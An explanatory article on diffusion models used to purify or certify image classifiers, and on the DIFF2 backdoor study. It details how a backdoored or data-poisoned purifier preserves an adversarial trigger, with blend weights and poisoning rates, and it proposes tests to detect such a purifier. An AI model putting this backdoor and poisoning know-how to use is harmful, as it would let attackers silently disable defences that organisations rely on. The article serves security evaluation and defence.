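# When a diffusion model added as a defence creates new security risks

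## How diffusion models protect classifiers, and what they add to the system

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove random noise from data. It is best known for generating images, which it does by starting from pure noise and removing it little by little until a picture appears. Since about 2021, researchers have also used diffusion models to defend image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories. The diffusion model cleans each picture before it reaches the classifier. This is meant to stop people from fooling the classifier with small, deliberate changes to its input.

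Defending a classifier with a diffusion model is appealing because the classifier needs no retraining. But every input then passes through a second large model, often one downloaded from a public site. Anyone considering this defence needs to know which attacks the second model stops and which new attacks it makes possible.

### Adversarial examples and how to count them

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The change is usually too faint to see. An attacker with access to the model finds it by computing gradients, which show how to change each pixel to raise the model's error fastest, and taking many small steps in that direction. An attacker without access can prepare the attack on a surrogate, their own substitute for the target model, and hope that it also fools the target.

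Researchers fix in advance how large the change may be. This limit is called the perturbation budget, and it is commonly measured in two ways. The ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") size of a change is the largest shift in any single pixel value. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker shift every pixel value by up to 8 levels. The ℓ2 size is the straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could shift one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

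There is no fixed conversion between the two budgets, because ℓ2 length grows with the number of values changed. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7. On a 224 × 224 photograph from ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes, changing every value by the same amount gives a length of about 12.

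Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a system classifies correctly. The clean accuracy drop is how much adding a defence reduces this share. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the system classifies correctly under a specified attack. A stronger attack lowers this share, so each figure applies only to the attack used to measure it.

Attack success rate is the share of attack inputs that produce any wrong answer, for an untargeted attack, or the particular answer the attacker chose, for a targeted one. Untargeted rates include the system's ordinary mistakes, so a system with 89% clean accuracy has an 11% attack success rate even when the attacker leaves the inputs unchanged.

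### Inside a diffusion model

Most of the defences build on the design that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out. Training starts by spoiling good images. For an image x₀, with pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the noisy version at timestep t is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise, a random number with standard deviation 1 for every pixel value. The number ᾱₜ ("alpha-bar") sets how much of the picture remains, from almost all of it when ᾱₜ is near 1 to almost none when it is near 0. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 timesteps and increased the variance of the noise added at each step linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule, ᾱₜ is about 0.90 at step 100 and about 0.00004 at step 1,000. The formula gives the noisy picture at any timestep directly, without adding the noise one step at a time.

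The trained network inside the model is the denoiser. It takes in the noisy image and the timestep, and it outputs ε̂(xₜ, t), a guess at the noise. One round of training picks an image, a random timestep and some random noise, mixes them by the formula above, and adjusts the weights to shrink the loss

‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

which is the squared distance between the noise that went in and the noise that the network predicted.

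A network that can predict the noise can also recover the picture. Subtract the predicted noise, rescale, and the result is an estimate of the clean image in a single shot:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ

Image generators remove noise gradually. At each timestep, they subtract part of the predicted noise and add a little fresh noise, then repeat the process on the slightly cleaner image until they reach step zero.

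This loss does not depend on a classifier or an attack. The network's defensive value is a by-product of learning to remove Gaussian noise from images like those in the training set. The loss puts almost no constraint on how the network behaves on images unlike those, which matters when somebody else trained the network.

### Purification

A purifier is a model that cleans an input before another model reads it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed a purifier called DiffPure, which needs only a ready-made diffusion model and a ready-made classifier. DiffPure first adds noise to the image, up to a small timestep t\*. It then runs the slow reverse process from t\* back to zero and passes the result to the classifier. The diffusion model and the classifier together form the guarded classifier, which should be evaluated as a whole because an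 attacker faces both at once.

This can work because the added noise hides a pattern that depends on thousands of tiny, coordinated shifts but leaves larger features, such as the outline of a horse, visible. For CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Nie and colleagues set t\* to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to about step 100 of 1,000. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the noise at that step has a standard deviation of about 0.32, and the attack can change a pixel by at most 0.063. Typical noise is therefore about five times as large as the biggest change the attacker may make.

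The defence depends on t\*, which sets how much noise is added. Nie and colleagues prove that the statistical distance between clean and attacked images shrinks steadily as both receive more noise. With too little noise they remain distinguishable, and the denoiser restores the attack along with the picture. A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original by the size of the attack plus two terms that grow with t\*. At t\* = 0 the image is unchanged, so only the attack's size remains in the bound. At a large t\* the noise also destroys the image's content, and the denoiser replaces it with a plausible picture that may belong to another class.

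Neither theorem gives the best value of t\*, so the authors looked for it by experiment. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as t\* increased, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best t\* was between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the kind of attack. On face photographs, with the larger budget of 16/255, they used far more noise, and robust accuracy was slightly better at a t\* of 0.5 than at 0.4.

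At t\* = 0.1, the guarded classifier reached 89.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70.6% robust accuracy against the standard AutoAttack suite at 8/255. The best comparable classifier trained on adversarial examples instead, without extra data, reached 65.2% robust accuracy. The robust figures come from 512 test images, so sampling error alone is about two percentage points.

The 2022 DiffPure scores also depend on the attack used to measure them. Nie and colleagues tried to run adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence and optimised through it. This is difficult with a purifier because the memory needed for an ordinary gradient calculation grows with the number of denoising steps, so they solved a second equation that recovers the gradient at constant memory. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, call the existing evaluations of DiffPure questionable because they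 rely on weak adaptive attacks.

A purifier uses fresh noise on each run, so the same photograph can come out slightly different and get a different label the second time. Each run on one input is a draw. Some systems answer from a single draw, while others combine several, for instance by majority vote. The rule for combining them is the readout. Robust accuracy measured with one readout does not carry over to another.

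### Denoised smoothing

Purification is an empirical defence, which holds until someone finds a better attack. The second use of diffusion models builds on randomized smoothing, in which a system classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, there is a proof that no small change to the input can change it.

Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how small. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The answer of the smoothed classifier then stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 size below

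R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Take σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. The bell curve gives Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof considers the worst case. Shifting the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Of all possible classifiers that give the leading label to 90% of the original cloud, the one that loses the most from this shift divides space with a flat boundary at right angles to it. For that classifier, the leading label's share falls to Φ(1.28 − shift/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. The share reaches one half when the shift is 1.28σ, which is again 0.64. Every other such classifier does at least as well, so the guarantee needs no assumption about how the network works inside.

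In practice nobody can compute pA exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They used a lower bound that left at most a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was wrong. Sampling also limits R, because the lower bound on pA stays below 1 even when the vote is unanimous. If the vote is too close, the system declines to answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly, with a proof that the prediction stays the same within a stated distance.

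Robust accuracy tends to overstate how robust a system is, because an attack that fails may have been a poor one. Certified accuracy tends to understate it, because some inputs without a certificate may still be safe.

An ordinary classifier, however, does poorly on noisy images because it was not trained on them. Its votes are spread across classes, so pA is small and the certified radius shrinks to zero. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) adds a denoiser that cleans each noisy image before it reaches the classifier. For a standard ImageNet classifier, this raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%. The protection still comes from the vote, so this denoiser, unlike DiffPure's, only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added. The paper states outright that the denoiser is not intended to find or remove the attacker's changes.

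Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, then used an off-the-shelf diffusion model as the denoiser. The one thing to settle is which timestep matches the noise level, and equating the two noise formulas gives the answer:

σ² = (1 − ᾱₜ) / ᾱₜ, or equivalently ᾱₜ = 1 / (1 + σ²)

For σ = 0.5, this means ᾱ = 1/1.25 = 0.8, which falls near step 145 on the schedule of Ho and colleagues. The system adds the noise to the image, multiplies the result by √0.8, runs the denoiser once at that timestep and classifies the output. In these experiments, it repeats these steps 10,000 times per ImageNet image and counts the predictions for each class.

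The units are easy to confuse because the diffusion model works on pixel values from −1 to 1, while papers usually report a radius on a 0-to-1 scale, which is half as wide. If σ = 0.5 refers to the wide scale, as it does in the calculation just given, the radius of 0.64 becomes 0.32 in the usual units. If σ = 0.5 refers to the 0-to-1 scale, the matching noise on the wide scale is 1.0 and the correct ᾱ is 0.5. An installer who mixes up the two scales will run the denoiser at the wrong timestep or claim twice the protection that exists.

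Running the denoiser once generally worked better than running the full reverse process. Carlini and colleagues found that repeated denoising produced sharper pictures but often invented details, sometimes causing the classifier to identify a different object. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also attributes accumulating error and longer running time to multi-step denoising. However, when Carlini and colleagues used a sampler that adds no fresh noise between steps, many steps gave better results than one (73.0% versus 64.0% clean accuracy for one CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 0.5). The fresh noise therefore seems to cause at least part of the problem.

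Diffusion models raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 to 71.1%, a large gain over earlier denoisers. This is partly because they train on many noise levels. In a CIFAR-10 comparison at σ = 0.5, the classifier reached 72.3% accuracy with an ordinary diffusion model and 60.1% with a model trained only on that noise level.

More noise (a higher σ) makes it possible to prove robustness over larger distances but lowers accuracy on clean images. The ImageNet classifier alone scores 88.6%. Inside the smoothed system, its clean accuracy was 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1.0.

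A buyer should also compare the certified radius with the attacks they expect. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on a 224 × 224 image covers an attack that changes every pixel value by about a third of one brightness level, far less than the eight levels allowed by 8/255. The same certificate covers larger changes if they are confined to a few pixels, but it guarantees nothing against an attack whose ℓ2 size exceeds the radius.

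### What the second model brings with it

In Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet system, the diffusion model has 552 million weights and the classifier it protects has 305 million. All of the diffusion model's weights affect the classifier's input. Few organisations train such a model themselves.

The weights are therefore the first place to look for security risks. A backdoor is hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The trigger might be a small square in one corner or a faint texture across the whole picture. In *Watch the Watchers! On the Security Risks of Robustness-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) built such a backdoor, called DIFF2, into diffusion models that otherwise cleaned images normally. In their main scenario, the attacker publishes the backdoored model for others to download.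 The attacker never sees the victim's classifier, so they design the trigger using a surrogate classifier.

An attacker can also achieve the same result through the training data. If a defender adapts a clean diffusion model to medical scans or traffic camera images, for example, anyone who can insert pictures into the adaptation set can influence what the model learns to preserve.

An attacker can use gradients even against a purifier that nobody has tampered with. Purification is a chain of calculations, and anyone with a copy of the weights can compute gradients back through it to find changes to the input that survive the cleaning. The length of the chain makes this hard, which for a while made purifiers look secure. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists the obstacles as vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness, and reports successful attacks that deal with them.

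The system also depends on random numbers, which account for much of DiffPure's measured defence. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one, clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.8%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. Some of that gap may exist only because randomness makes the attack harder to compute, with no real gain in safety. Smoothing depends on randomness more strictly, because its proof assumes Gaussian noise of the stated size. A random number generator that an attacker can predict or influence breaks that assumption.

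Smoothing also lets a system refuse to classify an input, which is sensible when the vote is close. But Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can deliberately cause close votes to force refusals.

A backdoor in the denoiser can still cause wrong answers when predictions are certified. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any base classifier, even one with a malicious denoiser inside it, but each certificate covers only one image and its immediate neighbourhood. A photograph with a trigger on it can lie outside the certified radius of the clean photograph. The system can then issue a new certificate for the triggered image, but that certificate would show only that the answer is stable, not that it is right.

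### Remaining weakness or added vulnerability

An attack that gets through a guarded classifier may exploit either a remaining weakness or an added vulnerability. A remaining weakness allows an attack that works without the defence and that the defence fails to stop. The owner is no worse off than before, apart from having spent money on the defence and gained false confidence in it. An added vulnerability allows an attack that works only because the defence was installed, so the owner would have been safer from that attack with the classifier alone.

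A single success rate for the guarded system cannot separate the two. Testers can tell them apart by running the same attack inputs through three systems: the classifier alone, the classifier behind a trusted defence, and the classifier behind the defence under review. A trusted defence is a model whose origin the tester can vouch for. Ideally, it has the same architecture, timestep and readout as the one under review, so that only the weights differ.

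In an example with invented numbers, a tester adds the same small pattern to 1,000 photographs. The classifier misclassifies 4% of them on its own, 11% behind a trusted purifier, and 83% behind the purifier under review. The pattern has little effect on the classifier alone, so the purifier under review has added a vulnerability. If the trusted purifier has a clean accuracy of about 89%, its 11% error rate can be explained without an attack, and running the same photographs without the pattern would confirm this. The jump to 83% comes from something specific to the purifier under review.

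Other combinations call for other remedies:

| Classifier alone | Behind the trusted defence | Behind the defence under review | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack fails | Attack fails | Attack works | Added vulnerability in this particular model |
| Attack fails | Attack works | Attack works | Added vulnerability that both defences share |
| Attack works | Attack fails | Attack works | Remaining weakness that a sound model would have removed |
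| Attack works | Attack works | Attack works | Remaining weakness that both defences share |

The third row is easy to overlook because comparing the system only with the bare classifier would suggest that the purifier is merely useless against this attack. The standard DIFF2 trigger of Li, Pang and colleagues belongs in this row. It already fools an undefended classifier, and a trusted purifier removes it, but the backdoored purifier lets it through. Strictly speaking, that is a remaining weakness, but the owner still lacks the protection that a working purifier would have provided. Replacing the model would help in the first and third rows, but probably not in the second and fourth if the replacement resembles the trusted purifier.

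The first row does not prove sabotage either. If the tester made the attack inputs by optimising through the purifier under review, those inputs are closely fitted to its weights and may fail on the trusted purifier only because its weights differ. A fair control is to put the same effort into an attack optimised through the trusted purifier and compare the two success rates. If both attacks succeed about equally often, the purifier under review is no more vulnerable than the trusted one, and the use of gradients explains the attack's success. If only the purifier under review fails, and the same fixed pattern defeats it across many images, a backdoor is the more likely explanation.

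## What a maliciously trained purifier can do

In the main DIFF2 scenario of Li and colleagues, the victim downloads a diffusion model, confirms that it performs as advertised, and installs it in front of a classifier. Anyone who knows the trigger can then add it to an image, and the classifier will usually misclassify that image.

The attacker controls only the weights of the diffusion model and, later, the images they submit. They do not control how much noise the victim adds, how many denoising steps the system runs or which random numbers it uses.

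Organisations download diffusion models because training one is expensive. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, mentions that training one model on bedroom photographs took more than two weeks on eight Nvidia V100 processors. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) also warns that a backdoor does more harm when the victim uses the model for purification or certification.

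So far the evidence comes from the laboratory. Li and colleagues cite a news report of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, but do not identify any of them as a purifier. They also describe diffusion-based defences as research tools not yet used in deployed systems.

### How the trigger survives cleaning

A trigger input is a blend of an ordinary image x and a fixed pattern r of the same size:

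x_r = (1 − α) · x + α · r

The mixing weight α is 0.05 by default, so the blend is 95% photograph. The same pattern works for every image.

The attacker needs the model to leave ordinary images intact during purification, so that it passes the victim's test, and to turn trigger inputs into images that the classifier gets wrong.

One way to do this is to choose a harmless trigger and train the denoiser to turn every input containing it into an adversarial example. The denoiser must then return ordinary images unchanged while altering those with the trigger. Once noise is added, a photograph looks almost the same with or without the trigger, so training pushes the same weights towards different outputs for nearly the same input. When Li and colleagues tried this, the model became noticeably worse at its normal work.

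DIFF2 avoids the conflict by making the trigger adversarial. The attacker chooses a pattern that already fools a surrogate classifier, so the denoiser only has to leave it in place. Training applies the ordinary noise-prediction loss to trigger inputs as well as normal images. Li and colleagues call the design symmetric because the correct output in both cases is the input image. The model learns to preserve trigger images as it does normal ones, and its existing behaviour barely changes.

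The pattern survives the noise even though it is faint. By default, these experiments add noise up to step 75. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, that noise has a standard deviation of about 32 brightness levels. If the pattern is itself a valid image, an α of 0.05 can change a pixel value by at most 12.75 levels, so no single pixel reveals the trigger.

But the trigger pattern is always the same, so a network that has learned it can combine faint evidence from all 3,072 values. If the photograph and the pattern have a root-mean-square difference of 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale, the trigger changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of roughly 0.05 × √3,072 × 0.4, or about 1.1. Noise along any one fixed direction has a standard deviation of about 0.13 on the same scale. The trigger therefore stands out by about eight standard deviations, or somewhat less in practice because photographs also vary along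 that direction. A benign denoiser has never learned the pattern and removes it with the noise.

Two experiments fit this account. When Li and colleagues shrank the trigger from the full 32 × 32 image to 16 × 16, the success rate fell from about 80% to about 10%, roughly the system's ordinary error rate. When they varied the amount of noise from step 25 to step 125, the success rate stayed near 78% at every setting, so a victim cannot remove the trigger by adding more noise within that range.

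Li and colleagues also prove a theorem to explain why the attack is feasible. It bounds the statistical distance between trigger images and the images that a benign model produces from noisy trigger images. If that distance is small, a little retraining should be enough to close it. However, one term in the bound disappears only as the input approaches pure noise, and a purifier keeps most of the picture, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem that the attack is feasible.

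### How large the trigger is

The reference attacks in the study are allowed to shift each pixel value by up to 8 levels. The trigger can exceed that limit, but only where the photograph and the pattern differ by more than 160 levels. The trigger's overall size, measured by ℓ2 length, is an estimated 1.1, compared with 1.7 for an attack that shifts every value by 8 levels.

Li and colleagues found the best balance between success and visibility at an α of about 0.06, which lets the DIFF2 trigger shift pixel values by up to 15.3 levels on the 0–255 scale. Robust accuracy at 8/255 does not cover this trigger, because it only tests shifts of up to 8 levels. A fair comparison between DIFF2 and ordinary adversarial examples would allow both the same maximum shift.

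### Why backdoors in image generators do not carry over

Researchers had already put backdoors into diffusion models that generate pictures. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) presented one called BadDiffusion. A generator normally starts from random noise. If that noise contains the trigger, such as a pair of eyeglasses, a BadDiffusion model always produces the same picture, which was a cat in one experiment. Without the trigger, the model generates ordinary faces.

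Chou and colleagues trained this behaviour by changing the noising process. In poisoned examples, the cat fades into a noisy image that contains the eyeglasses instead of into plain noise. The denoiser learns to run this process backwards, from eyeglasses to cat. Poisoning 5% of the training data was enough, and an attacker could implant the backdoor by briefly retraining a clean model. As with DIFF2, the victim tests the model before accepting it, here by comparing the quality scores of its pictures with the advertised scores.

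This attacker controls much less when the target is a purifier, because the defender supplies the noise and the attacker supplies only the photograph it is added to. Chou and colleagues allow for a trigger in a starting image, as when a model repairs a damaged picture, but the output is still one fixed picture. An attack on a purifier must produce a slightly altered version of each incoming photograph, because people would soon notice if the purifier replaced traffic signs with an unrelated picture.

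Li and colleagues adapted TrojDiff, another generator backdoor from 2023, to purification. One adaptation reached 61.1% success with only 59.0% clean accuracy, and another reached 76.5% success with 23.4% clean accuracy. Both would fail a basic acceptance test because their clean accuracy is so low. If the 76.5% counts any wrong answer as a success, the trigger contributed nothing, since the second system also gets 76.6% of ordinary images wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that TrojDiff, which was designed for generation, activates only approximately when the trigger arrives in an input image.

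### What the victim sees and what the attacker gains

The main experiment uses CIFAR-10 and a DDPM, the type of diffusion model that Ho and colleagues introduced. The victim's image classifier is the widely used ResNet-50, and the default surrogate is the smaller ResNet-18. PGD (projected gradient descent) is a standard gradient attack.

| Measure | Behind the benign purifier | Behind the backdoored purifier |
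|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Robust accuracy under PGD | 86.3% | 84.5% |
| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Untargeted success of the trigger | 11.6% | 81.7% |
| Targeted success of the trigger | 10.4% | 78.4% |

With the benign purifier, the trigger has almost no effect. The untargeted rate is 11.6%, less than one point above the 10.8% of ordinary images that the system already misclassifies. The targeted rate of 10.4% is also close to its baseline, because one in ten CIFAR-10 test images belongs to the target class. CIFAR-100 shows the effect of targeted attacks more clearly because it has 100 classes. Its targeted rate rises from 0.8% to 77.2%.

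Li and colleagues ran the diffusion model in four ways, some of them deterministic, and untargeted success stayed between 81.7% and 83.1%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that they sorted into eight classes, untargeted success rose from 37.2% to 70.5%.

The 81.7% figure seems to come from a trigger optimised on three surrogate classifiers, since a separate comparison shows 81.7% for three surrogates and 78.6% for ResNet-18 alone. Li and colleagues summarise the attack as cutting accuracy by more than 80%, but in the main experiment, accuracy on trigger inputs falls from 88.4% to 18.3%, or about 70 percentage points.

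The victim cannot find the backdoor with accuracy tests alone and has to look for the trigger. If the victim had the original model for comparison, 10,000 test images would be enough to notice a 1.8-point loss of robust accuracy. But the victim has only the backdoored version, and two honestly trained models could easily differ by that much.

The robust accuracy figures are probably too high for both models. Nie and colleagues measured 70.6% for DiffPure under AutoAttack at the same budget, more than 15 points lower, although with somewhat more noise. Li and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed near 90% when they raised the PGD budget to 20/255, which suggests that they optimised the attacks against the classifier alone. Their results don't show whether the backdoor also makes the model weaker against attacks optimised through the purifier.

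### Other classifiers and larger images

The attacker has to design the trigger without seeing the victim's classifier, so success depends on how well the trigger transfers between classifiers. A trigger optimised on ResNet-18 also worked against DenseNet-121 (78.4%) and DLA-34 (79.3%). All three are convolutional networks, which classify by combining small local patterns.

The attack's success rate fell to 35.4% against a vision transformer (ViT), which divides the image into patches and compares them with one another. That figure includes ordinary mistakes, since the system gets 13.3% of clean images wrong. The targeted success rate was 10.4%, about chance level.

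The trigger seems to be the limiting factor, because the same pattern fooled an unprotected ViT only 38.7% of the time. A backdoored purifier of this kind preserves the trigger's effect but does not strengthen it.

However, an attacker can design a better trigger. With a ViT added to the surrogates, success rose to 57.3% against ViT and was 54.6% against the Swin Transformer, a related design that was not among the surrogates. An unusual classifier is therefore not reliable protection if the attacker can guess its general type.

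A stronger pattern also makes the attack more successful. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, raising α from 0.06 to 0.10 increased success against ViT from 30.4% to 50.7%. The stronger pattern is easier to see, however, because an α of 0.10 can change a pixel by 25.5 levels. These measurements are somewhat noisy. The 30.4% at an α of 0.06 is lower than the 35.4% at the weaker default of 0.05, so gaps of about five points between experiments may mean little.

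On ImageNet photographs of 256 × 256 pixels, untargeted attacks succeeded 74.2% of the time against ResNet-50, 64.3% against DenseNet-121, 54.7% against DLA-34 and 45.7% against ViT, so larger images do not prevent the attack. But Li and colleagues may have used an easier selection of classes, in which case the exact figures may not carry over to the full 1,000-class task. ResNet-50 reached 89.4% clean accuracy behind the backdoored purifier, while the much larger classifier that Carlini and colleagues used reached 88.6% with no purifier.

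### Lost protection or a new vulnerability

The table applies the three-way comparison to untargeted success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | Classifier alone | Benign purifier | Backdoored purifier | Clean accuracy with the backdoored purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, adversarial by itself | 82.1% | 11.6% | 81.7% | 89.0% |
| Harmless 5 × 5 patch | Not reported | 11.6% | 87.3% | 80.6% |

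The default trigger is a remaining weakness because it fools an unguarded ResNet-50 82.1% of the time, and the backdoored purifier leaves that rate almost unchanged, whereas a benign one cuts it to 11.6%.

Li and colleagues describe the low rate with the benign purifier in place as a sign that neither the purifier nor the classifier responds to trigger inputs. But in their test of the classifier alone, it did respond to trigger inputs.

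The harmless trigger is more serious for the owner. It is a patch in the lower right corner that covers 25 of the image's 1,024 pixels, and the attacker does not optimise it to fool anything. The denoiser learns to turn images that contain the patch into adversarial examples. The untargeted success rate reaches 87.3%.

This is very probably an added vulnerability, but the published measurements do not prove it. Li and colleagues give no success rate for the patch on the unguarded classifier. An arbitrary patch in one corner is unlikely to cause many errors by itself, but some images might be sensitive to it. All but one of the benign-purifier figures also match those for the default trigger to a tenth of a point, which is surprising because the triggers differ and the process uses fresh random noise. The study may have reused the earlier baseline without measuring the patch separately.

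The harmless trigger also makes the attack easier to notice. Clean accuracy drops from 89.2% to 80.6% with DDPM, and from 91.8% to 70.5% with another sampler. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy under PGD falls by almost half, from 51.2% to 26.7%. Li and colleagues report that training often collapsed, which they attribute to the mismatch between the denoiser's input and its required output.

Other harmless triggers had similar problems. Blending in a cartoon picture gave 47.2% untargeted success and slightly warping the image gave 64.3%, both with clean accuracy near 81%. Li and colleagues also tried a different adversarial pattern for each image, which gave 59.2% success but only 47.6% clean accuracy. Those patterns resemble random noise, so a model that learns to preserve them also leaves noise in ordinary pictures.

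A drop to 80.6% accuracy alerts only buyers who know what accuracy to expect. In Li and colleagues' scenario, the victim checks the model against the attacker's own claims, so an attacker can avoid suspicion by advertising 80%. A buyer should compare it with independently published results for the same type of model, noise level and classifier. Attackers could also achieve a better trade-off, since these experiments don't show that a harmless trigger must reduce accuracy this much.

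### Poisoned fine-tuning data

A clean model from a reliable source can still acquire the backdoor if it is fine-tuned (trained further on images from the victim's own field) and some of those images are poisoned. Li and colleagues consider this realistic because many people fine-tune on images collected from the internet.

The symmetric design makes the poisoning simple in principle. A diffusion model learns to reproduce what its training images contain, so if some of them contain the trigger, ordinary training teaches the denoiser to preserve it. This training uses no labels, so a reviewer cannot detect the poisoning by looking for false ones.

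Li and colleagues fine-tuned a clean DDPM on CIFAR-10 data in which a small share of the images contained the trigger:

| Share of images with the trigger | Clean accuracy | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 89.0% | 41.5% |
| 1% | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| 2% | 88.9% | 79.1% |

If the victim uses all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 0.3% is 150 images and 2% is 1,000. At the highest rate, poisoning works about as well as supplying a backdoored model. Clean accuracy stays within half a point of the benign purifier's 89.2%, so the victim can't use it to detect the attack. The trigger is the default adversarial kind, so the attack again removes the purifier's protection rather than creating a new weakness. The experiment covers only CIFAR-10, and the rates could differ for medical scans or traffic images.

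*From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, a 2023 workshop paper on text-to-image diffusion models, reports that poisoned training images alone can make a model produce pictures that do not match the text. Unlike BadDiffusion, this attack does not require changes to the diffusion process. The poisoned models also reproduced the trigger more often than expected, which the paper calls trigger amplification.

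A defender therefore needs to check the model after fine-tuning, because checking the downloaded weights is not enough.

### What a certificate promises about a backdoored model

Li and colleagues also attacked denoised smoothing. They followed the method of Carlini and colleagues, with 10,000 noisy copies per image and 500 test images. These are the certified accuracies for CIFAR-10:

| Certified radius (ℓ2) | Benign, clean images | Benign, trigger images | Backdoored, clean images | Backdoored, trigger images |
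|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 59.8% | 59.8% | 8.7% |
| 1.0 | 48.3% | 46.7% | 44.2% | 17.4% |

At radius 0.5, the backdoor cuts certified accuracy on trigger images from 59.8% to 8.7% and hardly changes it on clean images. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding fall is from 27.4% to 2.4%.

This need not contradict the proof behind randomized smoothing. By the earlier estimate, the trigger changes a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.1, so the triggered image lies outside the region that a certificate of radius 0.5 covers. For the image to lie inside, the pattern would have to differ from the photograph by at most 0.18 (root mean square) instead of the assumed 0.4. An optimised pattern with many very dark and very bright values is unlikely to be that close to most photographs.

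The same estimate gives larger distances for other triggers. Replacing a 5 × 5 patch outright would move the image by about 3.5. A full-size trigger with an α of 0.05 would move a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph by about 7.8. The largest ImageNet radius that Carlini and colleagues report is 3.0, where certified accuracy is only 13.1%. Certificates at currently achievable radii would not cover triggers this large.

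A smaller trigger would fail because the guarantee holds even with a malicious denoiser. If the system certifies a clean photograph at radius 1.0, no trigger that moves the photograph by less than 1.0 can change the answer, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

The system can still certify a wrong answer for the trigger image itself. It is unclear how often this happens, because certified accuracy counts only images with the right label and a large enough radius. The fall to 8.7% could include confident wrong answers, refusals, and correct answers with a radius below 0.5. The difference would matter to an owner because a refusal can go to a human reviewer, but a certified mistake probably will not.

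In the trigger figures, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 8.7% at radius 0.5 to 17.4% at radius 1.0. This cannot happen with one model and one noise level, because any image certified at radius 1.0 is also certified at 0.5. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 also rises, from 2.4% to 4.7%. Sampling error on 500 images is too small to explain the CIFAR-10 rise.

Li and colleagues suggest that larger perturbations disrupt the trigger. But the certified radius is a distance in the guarantee, not the size of a perturbation added to the image. More smoothing noise could disrupt the trigger, so the explanation would make sense if the tests at radius 1.0 used more of it, but the study gives a noise level of 0.5 for both radii.

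The method Carlini and colleagues used may explain the confusion. They tested noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 and reported the best result at each radius. Choosing the best level separately for trigger images could not produce a rise either, because whichever level gave 17.4% at radius 1.0 would give at least 17.4% at radius 0.5. But the result for trigger images could rise if Li and colleagues chose the noise level at each radius by its results on clean images. Carlini and colleagues found that the best level for clean CIFAR-10 images was 0.25 at radius 0.5 and 0.5 at radius 1.0.

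The benign results also suggest that the settings differed. At radius 1.0, Li and colleagues report 48.3% for clean images, while Carlini and colleagues reached 26.1% to 36.4%, depending on the classifier and whether they had fine-tuned it. A difference in units could explain the gap. Carlini and colleagues halved their radii to put them on the usual 0-to-1 scale. If Li and colleagues did not, their radii of 0.5 and 1.0 would be 0.25 and 0.5 in the usual units, and their noise level of 0.5 would be 0.25.

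At those converted settings, Carlini and colleagues report 70.6% and 55.7% for a standard convolutional classifier. The DIFF2 study's 61.4% and 48.3% would then be a little lower, which is plausible for a different classifier. This explanation is still a guess, and it would not account for the rise. It also would not put the trigger inside the certified region, because the trigger's estimated length also doubles on the wider scale, to about 2.2.

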